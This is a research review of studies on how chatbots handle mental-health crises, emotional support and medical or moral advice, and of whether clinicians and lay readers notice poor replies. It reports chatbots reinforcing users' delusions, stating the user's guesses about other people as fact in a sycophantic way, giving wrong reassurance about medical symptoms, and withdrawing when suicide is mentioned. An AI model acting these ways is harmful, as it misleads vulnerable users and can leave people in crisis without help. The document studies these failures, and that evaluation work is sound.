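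Even when a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one recommended step towards help 35.3% of the time (15.9% for Muse Spark 1.2). Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though often a generic one. On those figures, about 2% of the conversations in which a model recognised the crisis offered no route to human help.

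The scores also favour long replies, which have more chances to meet a criterion. The top-scoring model's replies had a median length of 747 words, and a simple adjustment for length moved the model from first place to seventh. A therapist in Scholich and colleagues' study remarked that a highly stressed person would not read a long text, and VERA-MH rates an overwhelming list of resources as suboptimal. The reply that meets the most criteria may therefore not be the best one for the user.

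The VERA-MH study found a similar gap between noticing risk and acting on it. Clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and a preview version of Gemini 3. Only 1.5% of their ratings recorded a failure to notice possible risk, but 53.3% recorded a failure to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe. Older and smaller models show a milder pattern. In Badawi, Laskar and colleagues (2026), *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses*, two evaluators with psychiatric training gave 4,500 replies an average of 4.89 out of 5 for safety and 3.80 for guidance.

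Both DistressBench and VERA-MH use fairly short conversations, but many failures develop slowly. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that six major models tested by the company Mpathic mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* describes simulations in which concerning behaviour increased as conversations went on, especially when the simulated user had psychosis or mania. This behaviour often built up through validation and reassurance that seemed supportive at each step.

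Models can differ greatly. In April 2026, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five chatbots with a simulated user who was developing a delusion. Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini often reinforced the delusion, while Claude and GPT-5.2 responded more safely, according to OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026). But International Business Times UK reported that the test used only one simulated user, "Lee", whose conversation ran to 116 turns. The ranking might change with another user.

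Larger or newer models did not consistently show fewer of the behaviours linked to delusions in DelusionEval, a test that gave models real conversation histories from 18 people instead of simulated ones (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026). Longer histories led to substantially more harmful replies. Transluce's more encouraging results may differ because a real history can contain a delusion that earlier replies have already reinforced for weeks.

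### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

All these failure rates depend on clinicians' judgments, and Jafari and colleagues tested how closely those judgments agree. They wrote prompts about conditions including depression, psychosis and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), varying how severe the symptoms were and how directly the user described them. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. Three certified psychiatrists practised with the rubric together for 90 minutes, then each independently rated all 360 responses on eight factors, using five-point scales and without knowing which model had written each response.

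The table shows how far they agreed on each factor, as an intraclass correlation (ICC).

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of all three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
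| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

Jafari and colleagues treat reliability below 0.40 as poor, and the reliability of a single psychiatrist's rating was below that on every factor. Reliability was in about the same range for Chi and colleagues' lay raters, although they answered different questions about different responses.

The psychiatrists agreed poorly about responses to every condition, and least about the most dangerous ones, psychosis, suicide and self-harm. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement by the mean absolute deviation, here the typical distance of a rating from the group's average. On a five-point scale, it was 0.602 points for hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, and lowest for ADHD, at 0.461. The difference between suicide and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022), but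 it is only about a seventh of a point.

In interviews after the rating, each psychiatrist described a different priority. Expert A put safety first, generally passed responses that avoided harm, and gave the highest average rating, 4.19. Expert B, who averaged 3.76, cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help. B thought a safe reply could still fail if it was so cold that the person closed the chat and never tried again. Expert C, the strictest at 3.64, looked for attention to culture and personal circumstances, since a reply that works in one community might be wrong in another.

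The experts differed most over boundaries. Expert C gave a high mark only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few did, and C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. A's average was 3.82 and C's was 2.13. The midpoint of about 3 reflects neither psychiatrist's opinion.

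Yet Expert C seems to have judged most of the responses inadequate but harmless. C's average score for severity of harm was 4.73, the highest of the three experts, on a rubric where 5 means no foreseeable harm.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, and that averaging the ratings hides it. The ratings show a steady pattern: A rated a response higher than C did in 52% of comparisons and lower in only 15%. But only one person represents each outlook, and the interviews came after the ratings, so the psychiatrists may partly have been justifying scores they had already given. The ICCs are also low because all four models wrote fairly good responses, which left little difference in quality for the ratings to reflect. If C gives nearly everything a 2, C's scores have hardly any variation for the others to match.

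### Why a narrow rubric can produce more agreement

In the VERA-MH study, three clinicians from a pool of six rated each conversation. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. By the same measure, agreement among the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study ranged from −0.20 for boundaries to 0.21 for active listening.

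VERA-MH leaves its raters much less to decide. They fill in a 30-item form about specific behaviours, such as whether the chatbot asked at least one clear question about safety when it needed to. Experts A and C could both answer that, whatever they thought of the whole reply. The rubric also sets how much each fault matters. A chatbot that never mentions being an AI gets "suboptimal but low potential for harm", so a rater like C cannot fail it for that alone. A and C still disagree about how much that fault matters, but the rubric's developers decided the question before anyone began to rate.

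Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* also found good agreement between raters, with a kappa of 0.775 on five simple behaviours, including acknowledging the risk and providing a crisis resource. But raters do not always agree on narrow questions. The three clinicians who checked a sample of DistressBench responses reached a kappa of 0.64 across all criteria but only 0.274 on disclaimers. They also disagreed about whether a reply must name the person's distress or can show that it has recognised the distress in another way. When they labelled each turn of a conversation separately, their agreement was close to chance, at about 0.03.

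Raters can also agree on broad questions. CounselBench asked for general ratings of overall quality, empathy and specificity, and its raters reached alphas of 0.82 or 0.83 on these. This is most likely because they compared four answers to the same question, from sources whose average quality differed by as much as 1.7 points. Clinicians probably agree well with any rubric when some answers are much better than others, and benefit most from a precise one when the answers are close in quality.

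The six VERA-MH clinicians may have agreed more than outside clinicians would, because they all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the rubric, and received feedback after every 30 conversations. Even so, they were unanimous on only 336 of 450 ratings. When two of them disagreed, the most common combination was "best practice" from one and "high potential for harm" from the other. They disagreed most often, 34% of the time, over whether the chatbot had properly guided the user to human care.

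### Which failures users can fairly be tested on

Some failures would count against a reply under any of these standards. A competent reply does not encourage suicide, supply harmful information, confirm a delusion or discourage someone from seeking human help. If a person says they are in immediate danger, it directs them to someone who can help. When there are signs of suicidal thoughts, the chatbot asks about them at some point. If a user approves of a reply that clearly fails in one of these ways, researchers can count that as a mistake.

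Other supposed failures depend on whom the researchers ask:

- Experts A and C disagreed about whether a reply must say that it comes from an AI, and the DistressBench clinicians agreed poorly on disclaimers.
- VERA-MH treats diagnosing the user as potentially harmful. When Replika, a companion chatbot, wrote that a user seemed to have "symptoms of social anxiety", half of Scholich and colleagues' therapists liked the phrasing and half objected to the label.
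- Some CounselBench raters flagged suggestions of mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy as advice that needs a professional. VERA-MH lists evidence-based coping strategies under best practice.
- A chatbot that withdraws when someone mentions suicide may look cautious, but *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) warns that it can leave the person feeling dismissed or abandoned.

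A user who accepts a reply that has no disclaimer may share Expert A's outlook, so a study that scored this as an error would be measuring a difference of opinion. It is harder to classify replies that endorse the user's side in an everyday conflict. Therapists object when a chatbot judges people it has no information about, as they did with Pi, but none of these rubrics specifies how much siding with the user is too much.

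Researchers can avoid most disputed cases by using only replies that several clinicians independently judge the same way, but this leaves out the hard cases, as it did in Chi and colleagues' study.

The test replies should also resemble the failures that people are likely to meet. Openly dangerous replies have become rarer, and the common faults in the 2026 tests are omissions, such as failing to ask about safety. Omissions are probably harder to notice than bad advice, because everything in the reply may be kind and correct. A test that used only shocking replies would not measure whether users notice omissions. Researchers could show some people a complete reply and others the same reply without the question about safety, then compare how much each group trusts it.

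## Tests of whether ordinary people notice poor responses

Chi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether untrained readers notice a poor emotional response. Other researchers have tested readers on medical and moral advice, with results that seem contradictory at first. Readers in one medical study accepted nearly all the doubtful answers, while those in another rejected more than half of the wrong ones.

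### Soothing, reframing and endorsing

With the help of a clinical psychologist, Chi and colleagues listed nine things that a reply to a distressed person can do. Raters score the strength of each one that is present from 1 to 4. A factor analysis, which finds ratings that tend to rise and fall together, sorted the nine into three groups:

- Soothe: showing that the user's feelings make sense, calming the user down, and affirming the user's worth.
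- Reframe: offering another interpretation, explaining a psychological pattern, and disputing the user's view of who is to blame.
- Endorse: stating the user's guesses about other people as fact, agreeing with the user's moral judgement, and raising the emotional temperature.

Among the rubric's sample sentences, "They clearly don't respect you" gets a 3 because it states a guess about someone's motives as fact. "That's toxic behavior. You deserve better than people like that" gets a 4 because it condemns the person as well as the act. The reply about the cruel sister does something close to both. The other reply would count as reframing because it offers a specific alternative explanation, that the sister may be barely coping herself.

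The researchers used two sentences, beginning "You are a close friend" or "You are a licensed therapist", to give GPT-5.6 the role of friend or therapist. Both roles made the replies more soothing than having no role, by 0.35 standard deviations for the friend and 0.48 for the therapist. The friend also endorsed more (by 0.21) and reframed slightly less (by 0.08), while the therapist endorsed less (by 0.10) and reframed more (by 0.22). A reader who judged the replies only by how soothing they were would have little warning of this difference. The friend sounded no more worked up than the therapist, but it was 13 percentage points more likely to state guesses about other people as fact and 7 points more likely to agree with the user's moral judgement.

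GPT-5.6 endorsed venting posts more than requests for advice, even after Chi and colleagues adjusted for length, topic and negative feeling. The gap between friend and therapist was also wider for venting. People who vent tend to write in all-or-nothing terms, so GPT-5.6 agreed most with the posts that left the least room for doubt.

### What the readers missed

The 94 untrained readers answered questions about all nine behaviours in each reply and learned only afterwards that an AI had written the replies. For comparison, two annotators from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the 90 replies without knowing which role had produced them.

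The readers' majority vote caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement. The plausible range for the true rate is 42% to 75%, but this is probably too narrow because it treats the instances as independent, when up to three could come from the same reply. Individual readers agreed with one another so little about endorsement (an ICC of 0.08) that the true agreement could be zero. As the *d′* calculation suggested, readers may have missed endorsement mainly because they were reluctant to say it was present.

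Two language models agreed with the annotators about endorsement more closely than the readers did. Weighted kappa with the annotators' average was 0.63 and 0.65 for the models and 0.41 for the readers' average. A rater who knows what to look for can therefore find signs of endorsement in the text. But the models used the full rubric with all its sample sentences, while the readers had a version adapted for lay people.

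The readers also rated the friend and therapist replies about equally helpful on the scale from 0 to 4, and the replies with no role only slightly lower. Chi and colleagues had decided in advance to treat the friend and therapist replies as equivalent if their ratings differed by less than half a point, and the difference was well within that margin. The average ratings for desirability were also close.

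This is weaker evidence that readers miss the fault than it may seem. Suppose every reader noticed when a reply stated a guess as fact and took off a whole point for it. If the friend stated guesses as fact 13 percentage points more often than the therapist, its average rating would fall by only 0.13 points, and the team would still have called the two equivalent. Comparing the ratings of replies that did and didn't state a guess as fact, whatever the role, would better test whether readers penalise it.

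The detection rate is an imperfect measure of whether readers notice poor replies, because an endorsement such as "that was unfair" is sometimes justified. The annotators' agreement on endorsement was 0.40, half that for soothing, and with so few replies the true figure could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. The readers were also judging single replies to strangers, and Chi and colleagues did not measure whether endorsement harmed anyone. The study therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that people often fail to see that a kind reply takes the writer's side when researchers ask them directly whether it does.

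### Doubtful medical answers

Medical advice is easier to check for accuracy. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patients' questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had GPT-3, which is several generations behind current models, answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and the researchers sorted the answers into high and low accuracy. They then used 30 answers of each kind, along with 30 from doctors, in three experiments with about 100 people each.

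In one experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. In another, 96 people each rated ten answers without knowing who had written them.

| Rating | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1 to 5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
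| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

*People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* reports that people trusted low-accuracy AI answers at least as much as doctors' answers. On the MIT Media Lab project page, the researchers describe this as a strong tendency to follow "potentially harmful medical advice".

But a "low accuracy" rating often didn't mean that an answer was wrong. The physicians were told to choose "maybe" when an answer was debatable or depended heavily on the situation. An answer with two maybes and two yeses went into the high group, while one with three maybes and one yes went into the low group, even though nobody had called it inaccurate. One physician choosing "maybe" instead of "yes" could therefore move an answer from the high group to the low group.

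The physicians also knew they were judging an AI. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. The doctors' answers were brief posts on a website, and lay readers found them harder to understand than the AI's. So it is not clear that the public is mistaken when it rates the two about equally.

The important comparison for whether people notice poor answers is between the high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers. The high-accuracy answers scored better on every row of the table, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With only 30 answers in each group, Shekar and colleagues could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart.

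In the third experiment, each participant saw a randomly chosen label that attributed all the answers to a doctor, an AI or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in the high-accuracy AI answers to 4.55, from 4.10 under the "AI" label, but did not significantly change trust in the low-accuracy ones. Perhaps readers sensed a weakness in the low-accuracy answers that the "doctor" label could not offset. The result may also be due to chance, since the researchers made many such comparisons.

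In one of the published examples, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the treatment for that. GPT-3 replied that surgery might help but that "this is not guaranteed". That reply would not sound wrong to a reader who did not already know the answer.

### Errors made to order

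*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) found that people were much more sceptical. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI tool write three chatbot replies about each of five complaints, two accurate and one inaccurate, and showed 115 people, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, all 15 replies. People trusted the inaccurate replies about 2 points less on a seven-point scale, but the share who recognised an inaccurate reply varied widely.

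| Inaccurate advice about | Called it inaccurate | Neutral | Called it accurate | Intended tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 41.7% | 31.3% | 27.0% | Tentative |
| Rash | 58.3% | 20.0% | 21.7% | Confident |
| Headache with visual disturbance | 41.7% | 22.6% | 35.7% | Tentative |
| Heartburn | 76.5% | 12.2% | 11.3% | Confident |
| Child with high fever | 71.3% | 11.3% | 17.4% | Confident |

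Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people spot false reassurance more easily when the symptom is widely known to be dangerous, such as chest pain or fever in a child. The fever result fits this, but people were much worse at spotting the error about chest pain than the one about heartburn.

The wording of the replies may explain more. The heartburn reply told the user to ignore the problem because "Heartburn is never dangerous", a sweeping claim that is easy to doubt. The headache reply said "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration", which could easily be true. People rejected the two tentative errors least often, at 41.7% each, and rejected the three confident ones 58% to 77% of the time. This is the opposite of what one would expect if a confident tone made people more likely to accept bad advice.

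However, five errors are too few to be conclusive, and the order of the replies could also explain the result. Everyone saw the replies in the same order, apparently with chest pain first and heartburn and fever last. By the time they reached the last replies, they had already seen several wrong answers and may have been looking for more.

The study concluded that tone mattered little, because people rated the chatbot as confident whether its wording was confident or tentative. Those ratings seem to follow accuracy instead. Average ratings of how confident a reply sounded ranged from 3.9 to 4.3 for the five inaccurate replies and from 4.8 to 5.8 for the ten accurate ones. People may call a reply confident partly because they believe it, which would make the rating a poor measure of tone.

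The results for disclaimers have a similar problem. Replies with a disclaimer did not consistently make people more willing to seek a second opinion. But six of the seven replies with a disclaimer gave accurate advice, compared with four of the eight without one. If wrong advice makes people want a second opinion, this difference would hide any benefit of the disclaimers. The disclaimers also varied in wording.

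People who fail to recognise an error may still protect themselves from it. Only 41.7% called the chest-pain reply inaccurate, but 87.8% said they would seek a second opinion after reading it. In practice they might not, especially at night or with no doctor nearby.

Age, self-rated health literacy and previous use of chatbots for medical advice were not significantly associated with trust. Health literacy may still help people spot errors, because Denecke and Gabarron tested whether people with higher literacy trusted the replies more or less overall, not whether they were better at distinguishing accurate replies from inaccurate ones.

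### Why the two medical studies disagree

The table below shows the results of all three studies in the same form. The figures for Denecke and Gabarron come from pooling their published counts, and those for Shekar and colleagues are the shares of people who said an answer was not valid.

| Study | What readers had to notice | Flagged when present | Flagged when absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | Endorsement (majority vote) | 60% | 14% |
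| Denecke and Gabarron | Inaccurate medical advice | 58% | 14% |
| Shekar and colleagues | Medical answers that physicians doubted | 13% | 5% |

The top two rows are probably similar by coincidence, since one combines about three readers' votes and the other counts individuals. The large gap between the two medical studies has several likely causes.

The errors came about in different ways. GPT-3 was asked to answer the question, so its weak answers were usually nearly right. Denecke and Gabarron asked for inaccurate replies, and a model told to write a wrong answer is likely to write an obviously wrong one. They also labelled the replies themselves, without a clinician, and many members of the public can probably see the errors that two researchers could confidently label on their own.

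People in their study could also compare the wrong replies with accurate ones. Each wrong reply seems to have come between two accurate ones about the same complaint, and one accurate reply about chest pain told the user to call emergency services immediately. Shekar and colleagues gave people ten unrelated questions with one answer each. Chatbot users, too, usually get one reply and have nothing to compare it with.

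The studies also asked different questions. One asked whether the advice was accurate, with a neutral option. The other asked whether the answer was "valid", yes or no, and some people may have said yes to any answer that addressed the question. When Shekar and colleagues asked participants whether they would follow the advice, they told them to imagine asking their own doctor, which probably made them more willing to follow it.

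The two studies are therefore compatible. People reject many errors that are blatant or contradict something they have just read, but they accept most debatable answers. Neither study shows how often the public detects bad medical advice in general, because the rate depends heavily on which bad advice the researchers chose.

### Choosing badly with a capable model

In both medical studies, people judged finished answers, but a real user also has to describe the problem, ask follow-up questions and decide what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this whole process with 1,298 people in Britain in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each person imagined having a medical problem described to them, such as a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, then named the conditions it might be and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.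 Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which newer models have since overtaken. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the models the full description, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who consulted the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the comparison group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

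In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out important details. This helps explain why the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations with real people. But only about half that share of people named a relevant condition in their own answer, so many users left out a correct suggestion that the model had given them.

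The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in users' final lists, 38.7% were correct, compared with about 34% if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random, so their own judgement added very little. One user explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

Some errors would have been almost impossible for a user to detect. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Neither could know what advice the other had received. But some users did steer the conversation away from a model's mistakes, and one held back a detail to test the model's suggestions against it later.

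### What carries over to emotional advice

Users also leave out important details in emotional conversations, where the missing part may be another person's side of the story. The woman whose sister isn't answering can describe the three messages but not what her sister thought of them. Some users in the study by Bean and colleagues limited what the model could say by asking narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" The woman would do the same if she asked, "Is she punishing me?"

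The detection rates themselves probably don't carry over to emotional questions. A patient can look up whether heartburn is ever dangerous, but a woman whose sister has gone quiet can't look up why. She does know her sister, though, while few patients know much about their own disease. It is hard to say which difference matters more, because none of these researchers tested people on replies to their own problems.

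The errors also differ in kind. The medical errors quoted above play down a symptom, and most people have learned that some symptoms need attention, such as chest pain, which can mean a heart attack. Far fewer have learned to be wary when a sympathetic listener agrees with them about a relative's motives. Such agreement takes the user's worry seriously, whereas people may have noticed the problem with the heartburn reply because it was dismissive. They may therefore find mistaken agreement harder to notice than the errors in the study by Denecke and Gabarron, but nobody has compared the two directly.

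### Bad reasons for moral advice

Moral advice is closer to the emotional case because it often concerns family and friends and has no answer to look up. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used everyday dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one, a person has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then learns it would sell for $300 online. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point scale from selfish to altruistic, before and after a chatbot recommended the selfish option.

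The 663 participants in the main experiment each saw one of three versions of the recommendation. One gave sensible reasons, such as that the extra money would be useful. Another gave no reasons and filled the space by restating the dilemma. The third gave absurd reasons, including that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price.

The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, and sensible reasons were no more persuasive. The absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if nothing looks badly wrong, go along with it. They had not predicted that absurd reasons would backfire, so that result needs repeating. The finding that sensible reasons add nothing is more secure, because *Justification optional*, an experiment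 with 1,269 people, also found that they accepted moral advice no more readily when it included reasons, whether they believed the adviser was a chatbot or a human.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, cite the laptop experiment as evidence that people do not adopt AI advice blindly. The experiment does support that, but nonsense about sentient laptops is far easier to spot than any poor advice a current chatbot is likely to give about a family quarrel. The comparison between sensible reasons and no reasons is closer to what users face, and in that comparison the quality of the argument had no measurable effect on what people decided.

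People did notice the difference in quality, however. They rated the chatbot's reasons higher when they were sensible, and said that those reasons had made them rethink more. An earlier experiment in the same series, with 490 people, had a similar result. Before the dilemma, the chatbot gave some participants useful advice on other problems and gave the rest nonsense, such as daily interpretive dance for lazy teammates. Those who had read the nonsense rated the chatbot's advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the others. Both groups then read the same competent advice about the dilemma, and it changed the two groups' answers by about the same amount.

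This may have been reasonable, since a poor adviser can still make a good point. But it means that even a user who thinks less of a chatbot because of its earlier mistakes may accept its next plausible reply.

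## Why fluent, empathic responses are rated so highly

People usually rate supportive replies from AI as more empathic than those from humans. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which all 19 comparisons favoured AI, by about half a standard deviation on average. Another review pooled 13 studies and reached the same result. But *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that those studies dealt mostly with written text, often used stand-ins for patients as raters and relied heavily on unvalidated measures.

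High ratings could mean that AI writes good emotional support, or that raters reward stylistic features that AI can add to any reply, whether or not the advice is sound.

### How a well-liked reply is built

Gueorguieva and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Twenty-seven people with degrees in psychology or a related field also wrote 290 replies to the same posts, as if to a close friend. Raters who did not know who wrote each reply gave the human replies an average of 3.71 out of 5 for empathy. The three models' averages were between 4.14 and 4.20.

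Coders then labelled each phrase with one of ten "tactics", such as advice or validation. In the AI replies, the tactics tended to come in the same order:

1. Often, an expression of sympathy, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that".
2. Paraphrase and validation, in either order and sometimes repeated. The model restates what the person is going through and tells them that their feelings make sense.
3. Sometimes, more sympathy or a compliment about the person's strength.
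4. Advice and information, which the model links back to the person's own situation.
5. More validation or encouragement, or a more hopeful way to see the problem.
6. More advice and information, after which steps 5 and 6 may repeat.

One person had written about rages over a video game that led to self-harm. GPT-4 Turbo began with "I'm really sorry to hear that", restated the problem and said it was "understandable to feel passionate" about a game. It praised the person for recognising the problem, then gave six numbered suggestions, starting with time limits and ending with a therapist. It closed by telling the person they were not alone. It never asked whether the person was safe, and clinicians using a rubric like VERA-MH would probably mark it down for that.

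Between 83% and 90% of each model's replies followed this template, compared with 40% of the human replies. Because the researchers had built the template from these same replies, they tested it again on 1,000 new posts and three newer models, which have since been superseded. It fitted 60% to 83% of the AI replies but only 6% of the top-voted human comments.

The template leaves out three of the ten tactics: sharing a similar experience, offering personal help and asking questions. On Reddit, 68% of the human comments included a personal experience, which probably explains much of the gap. The lack of questions matters more for competence. Only 1% to 11% of each model's replies in the first set contained a question, whereas the therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study asked for more detail about twice as often as the chatbots did. Both replies to the woman whose sister isn't answering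 open with sympathy and a paraphrase, but the better one departs from the template by asking what the sister has said.

The study did not test whether the template causes the high ratings. A first step would be to compare the ratings of human replies that follow the template with the ratings of those that don't.

### Blind comparisons with professionals

Comparing AI with practising professionals is a harder test than comparing it with people who only have a psychology degree. *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025) used six readers' questions and the experts' published answers from a mental health column in a Swedish newspaper. GPT-4 also answered each question in the style of the column, with 20 other columns to draw on. The researchers removed bullet points and other signs of AI writing, then asked 43 licensed clinicians to rate the answers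 without telling them who had written each one.

The clinicians rated the AI's answers higher than the experts' for sharing the reader's feelings (3.45 against 3.05 out of 5) and for the drive to help (3.66 against 3.27). The AI also scored slightly higher for understanding the reader's perspective and for scientific quality, but these differences could be due to chance. The study was designed for 64 clinicians, so it could easily have missed a small difference in either direction.

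In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from a public counselling site and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The 150 users who took part rated the AI's answers higher on all five measures, including clarity, supportiveness and respect. The 23 licensed therapists mostly agreed, and also rated the AI's answers as more professionally acceptable, though many of the therapists' results would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

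Yet 76% of the users said they would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist, and none strongly preferred AI. About a quarter of the therapists would recommend AI for general mental health information, but only 4% would recommend it for the kind of advice given in therapy sessions. These answers are compatible with the ratings, because a rating of one written answer doesn't measure whether the respondent can ask questions, notice changes from week to week and be held responsible for mistakes, as a therapist can.

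*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports four studies in which people tended to choose a human to reply to them but rated the AI's replies as more empathic. Some participants described real problems of their own, according to the researchers' summary, *Do people want empathy from AI?* But people rated only replies from the source they had chosen, so those who chose AI may have been more favourable to it from the start.

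*When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT's replies with the best replies from human experts. Thirteen experts, most of them psychologists, wrote replies to invented scenes from couple therapy, knowing they were competing with ChatGPT. They then voted for the best human reply to each of the 18 scenes. 830 US adults rated the replies on five qualities, including empathy and cultural competence.

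ChatGPT averaged 27.7 and the experts 26.1 on a scale from 5 to 35. The difference is about a third of a point on each seven-point question, though Hatch and colleagues call it large. ChatGPT's instructions also described in detail the qualities to aim for, which closely matched those the panel rated, and the researchers chose the best of its several attempts.

### What the visible cues contribute

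Length is the most obvious difference. In Hatch and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's replies were 1.9 times as long as the experts'. In Wang and colleagues' data, a randomly chosen ChatGPT answer would be longer than a randomly chosen therapist's answer about 98% of the time. Readers may take a long reply as a sign of effort or concern. But length can't fully explain the ratings, because in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study Llama and Qwen were rated higher than the human writers even though their replies were shorter, averaging 147 and 166 words against 234.

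In Wang and colleagues' study, users rated the AI's answers as clearer than the therapists', but the therapists' answers scored as easier to read on the usual formula, Flesch Reading Ease, which is based on the length of sentences and words. The therapists' answer had the better score in roughly eight out of ten random pairings, even though the paper's abstract describes the AI's answers as more readable. The formula ignores how a text is organised, so an answer with long words but a clear order could score badly and still be easy to follow. Or users may have called an answer clear because they liked it.

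If AI text does feel easier to read, this could affect whether people believe it. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily someone takes in information. Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz (1999) showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easily read statements true more often than chance, but not the others. Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh (2000) found a similar effect with rhyming sayings. People thought "Woes unite foes" more accurate than "Woes unite enemies", and the effect shrank when the researchers told them to separate the wording from the meaning.

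Fluent responses are likely rated highly because familiar information is easy to process and often true, so people learn to treat ease as a sign of truth. This shortcut fails when the ease comes from something unrelated to truth, such as the colour of the text. A language model can phrase a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, so ease would be a poor guide to whether its advice is right.

The comparisons with professionals are only indirect evidence that AI support seems truer when it is easy to read. In *AI aversion?*, a Norwegian study by Brandtzaeg and Skjuve (2026), 25% of the young people who did not know who wrote the answers praised ChatGPT's as easy to understand, and 9% said the same of the health professionals'. But they were explaining which answer they would recommend, not whether they thought it was true. A proper test would vary how easy the same advice is to read, which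 neither this study nor the comparisons with therapists did.

Naming the feeling is a different kind of cue because the user can check it. The woman knows whether unanswered messages feel like a second loss. If the chatbot describes the feeling correctly, she has good reason to think it has picked up what she wrote, but no more reason than before to trust its conclusions about her sister. All six models in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study paraphrased the person's situation or feelings in at least 95% of their replies, so this cue hardly distinguishes one AI reply from another.

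Reassurance can go beyond acknowledging feelings to making claims about the facts. One of Gueorguieva and colleagues' examples of validation, "You're not overreacting", comforts the person but also implies that the situation justifies the reaction. Another, "that was out of your control", could be exactly what the bereaved woman wants to hear about the delay in getting her father to hospital, but the chatbot can't know whether it is true. A rater who scores such a sentence for empathy doesn't have to consider its accuracy.

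### What changes when people know the author

Readers in most of these studies could barely tell who had written what. The Swedish clinicians guessed the author correctly 45% of the time. Hatch and colleagues' panel guessed correctly 51.2% of the time for ChatGPT's replies and 56.1% for the experts'. Those rates give a *d′* of 0.18, almost the same as the 0.17 for the psychiatrists who read counselling transcripts in Jha and colleagues' study.

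Wang and colleagues' participants seem to have done better. They were right about both answers to a question 45% to 60% of the time, which Wang and colleagues compare with 16% for someone who picks points on the rating scale at random. But a reader who assumed that one answer came from a human and the other from an AI would be right half the time by guessing.

The guesses were poor but closely related to the ratings. The table shows the panel's average ratings in Hatch and colleagues' study, on the scale from 5 to 35.

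| Actual author | Reader thought a therapist wrote it | Reader thought ChatGPT wrote it |
|---|---|---|
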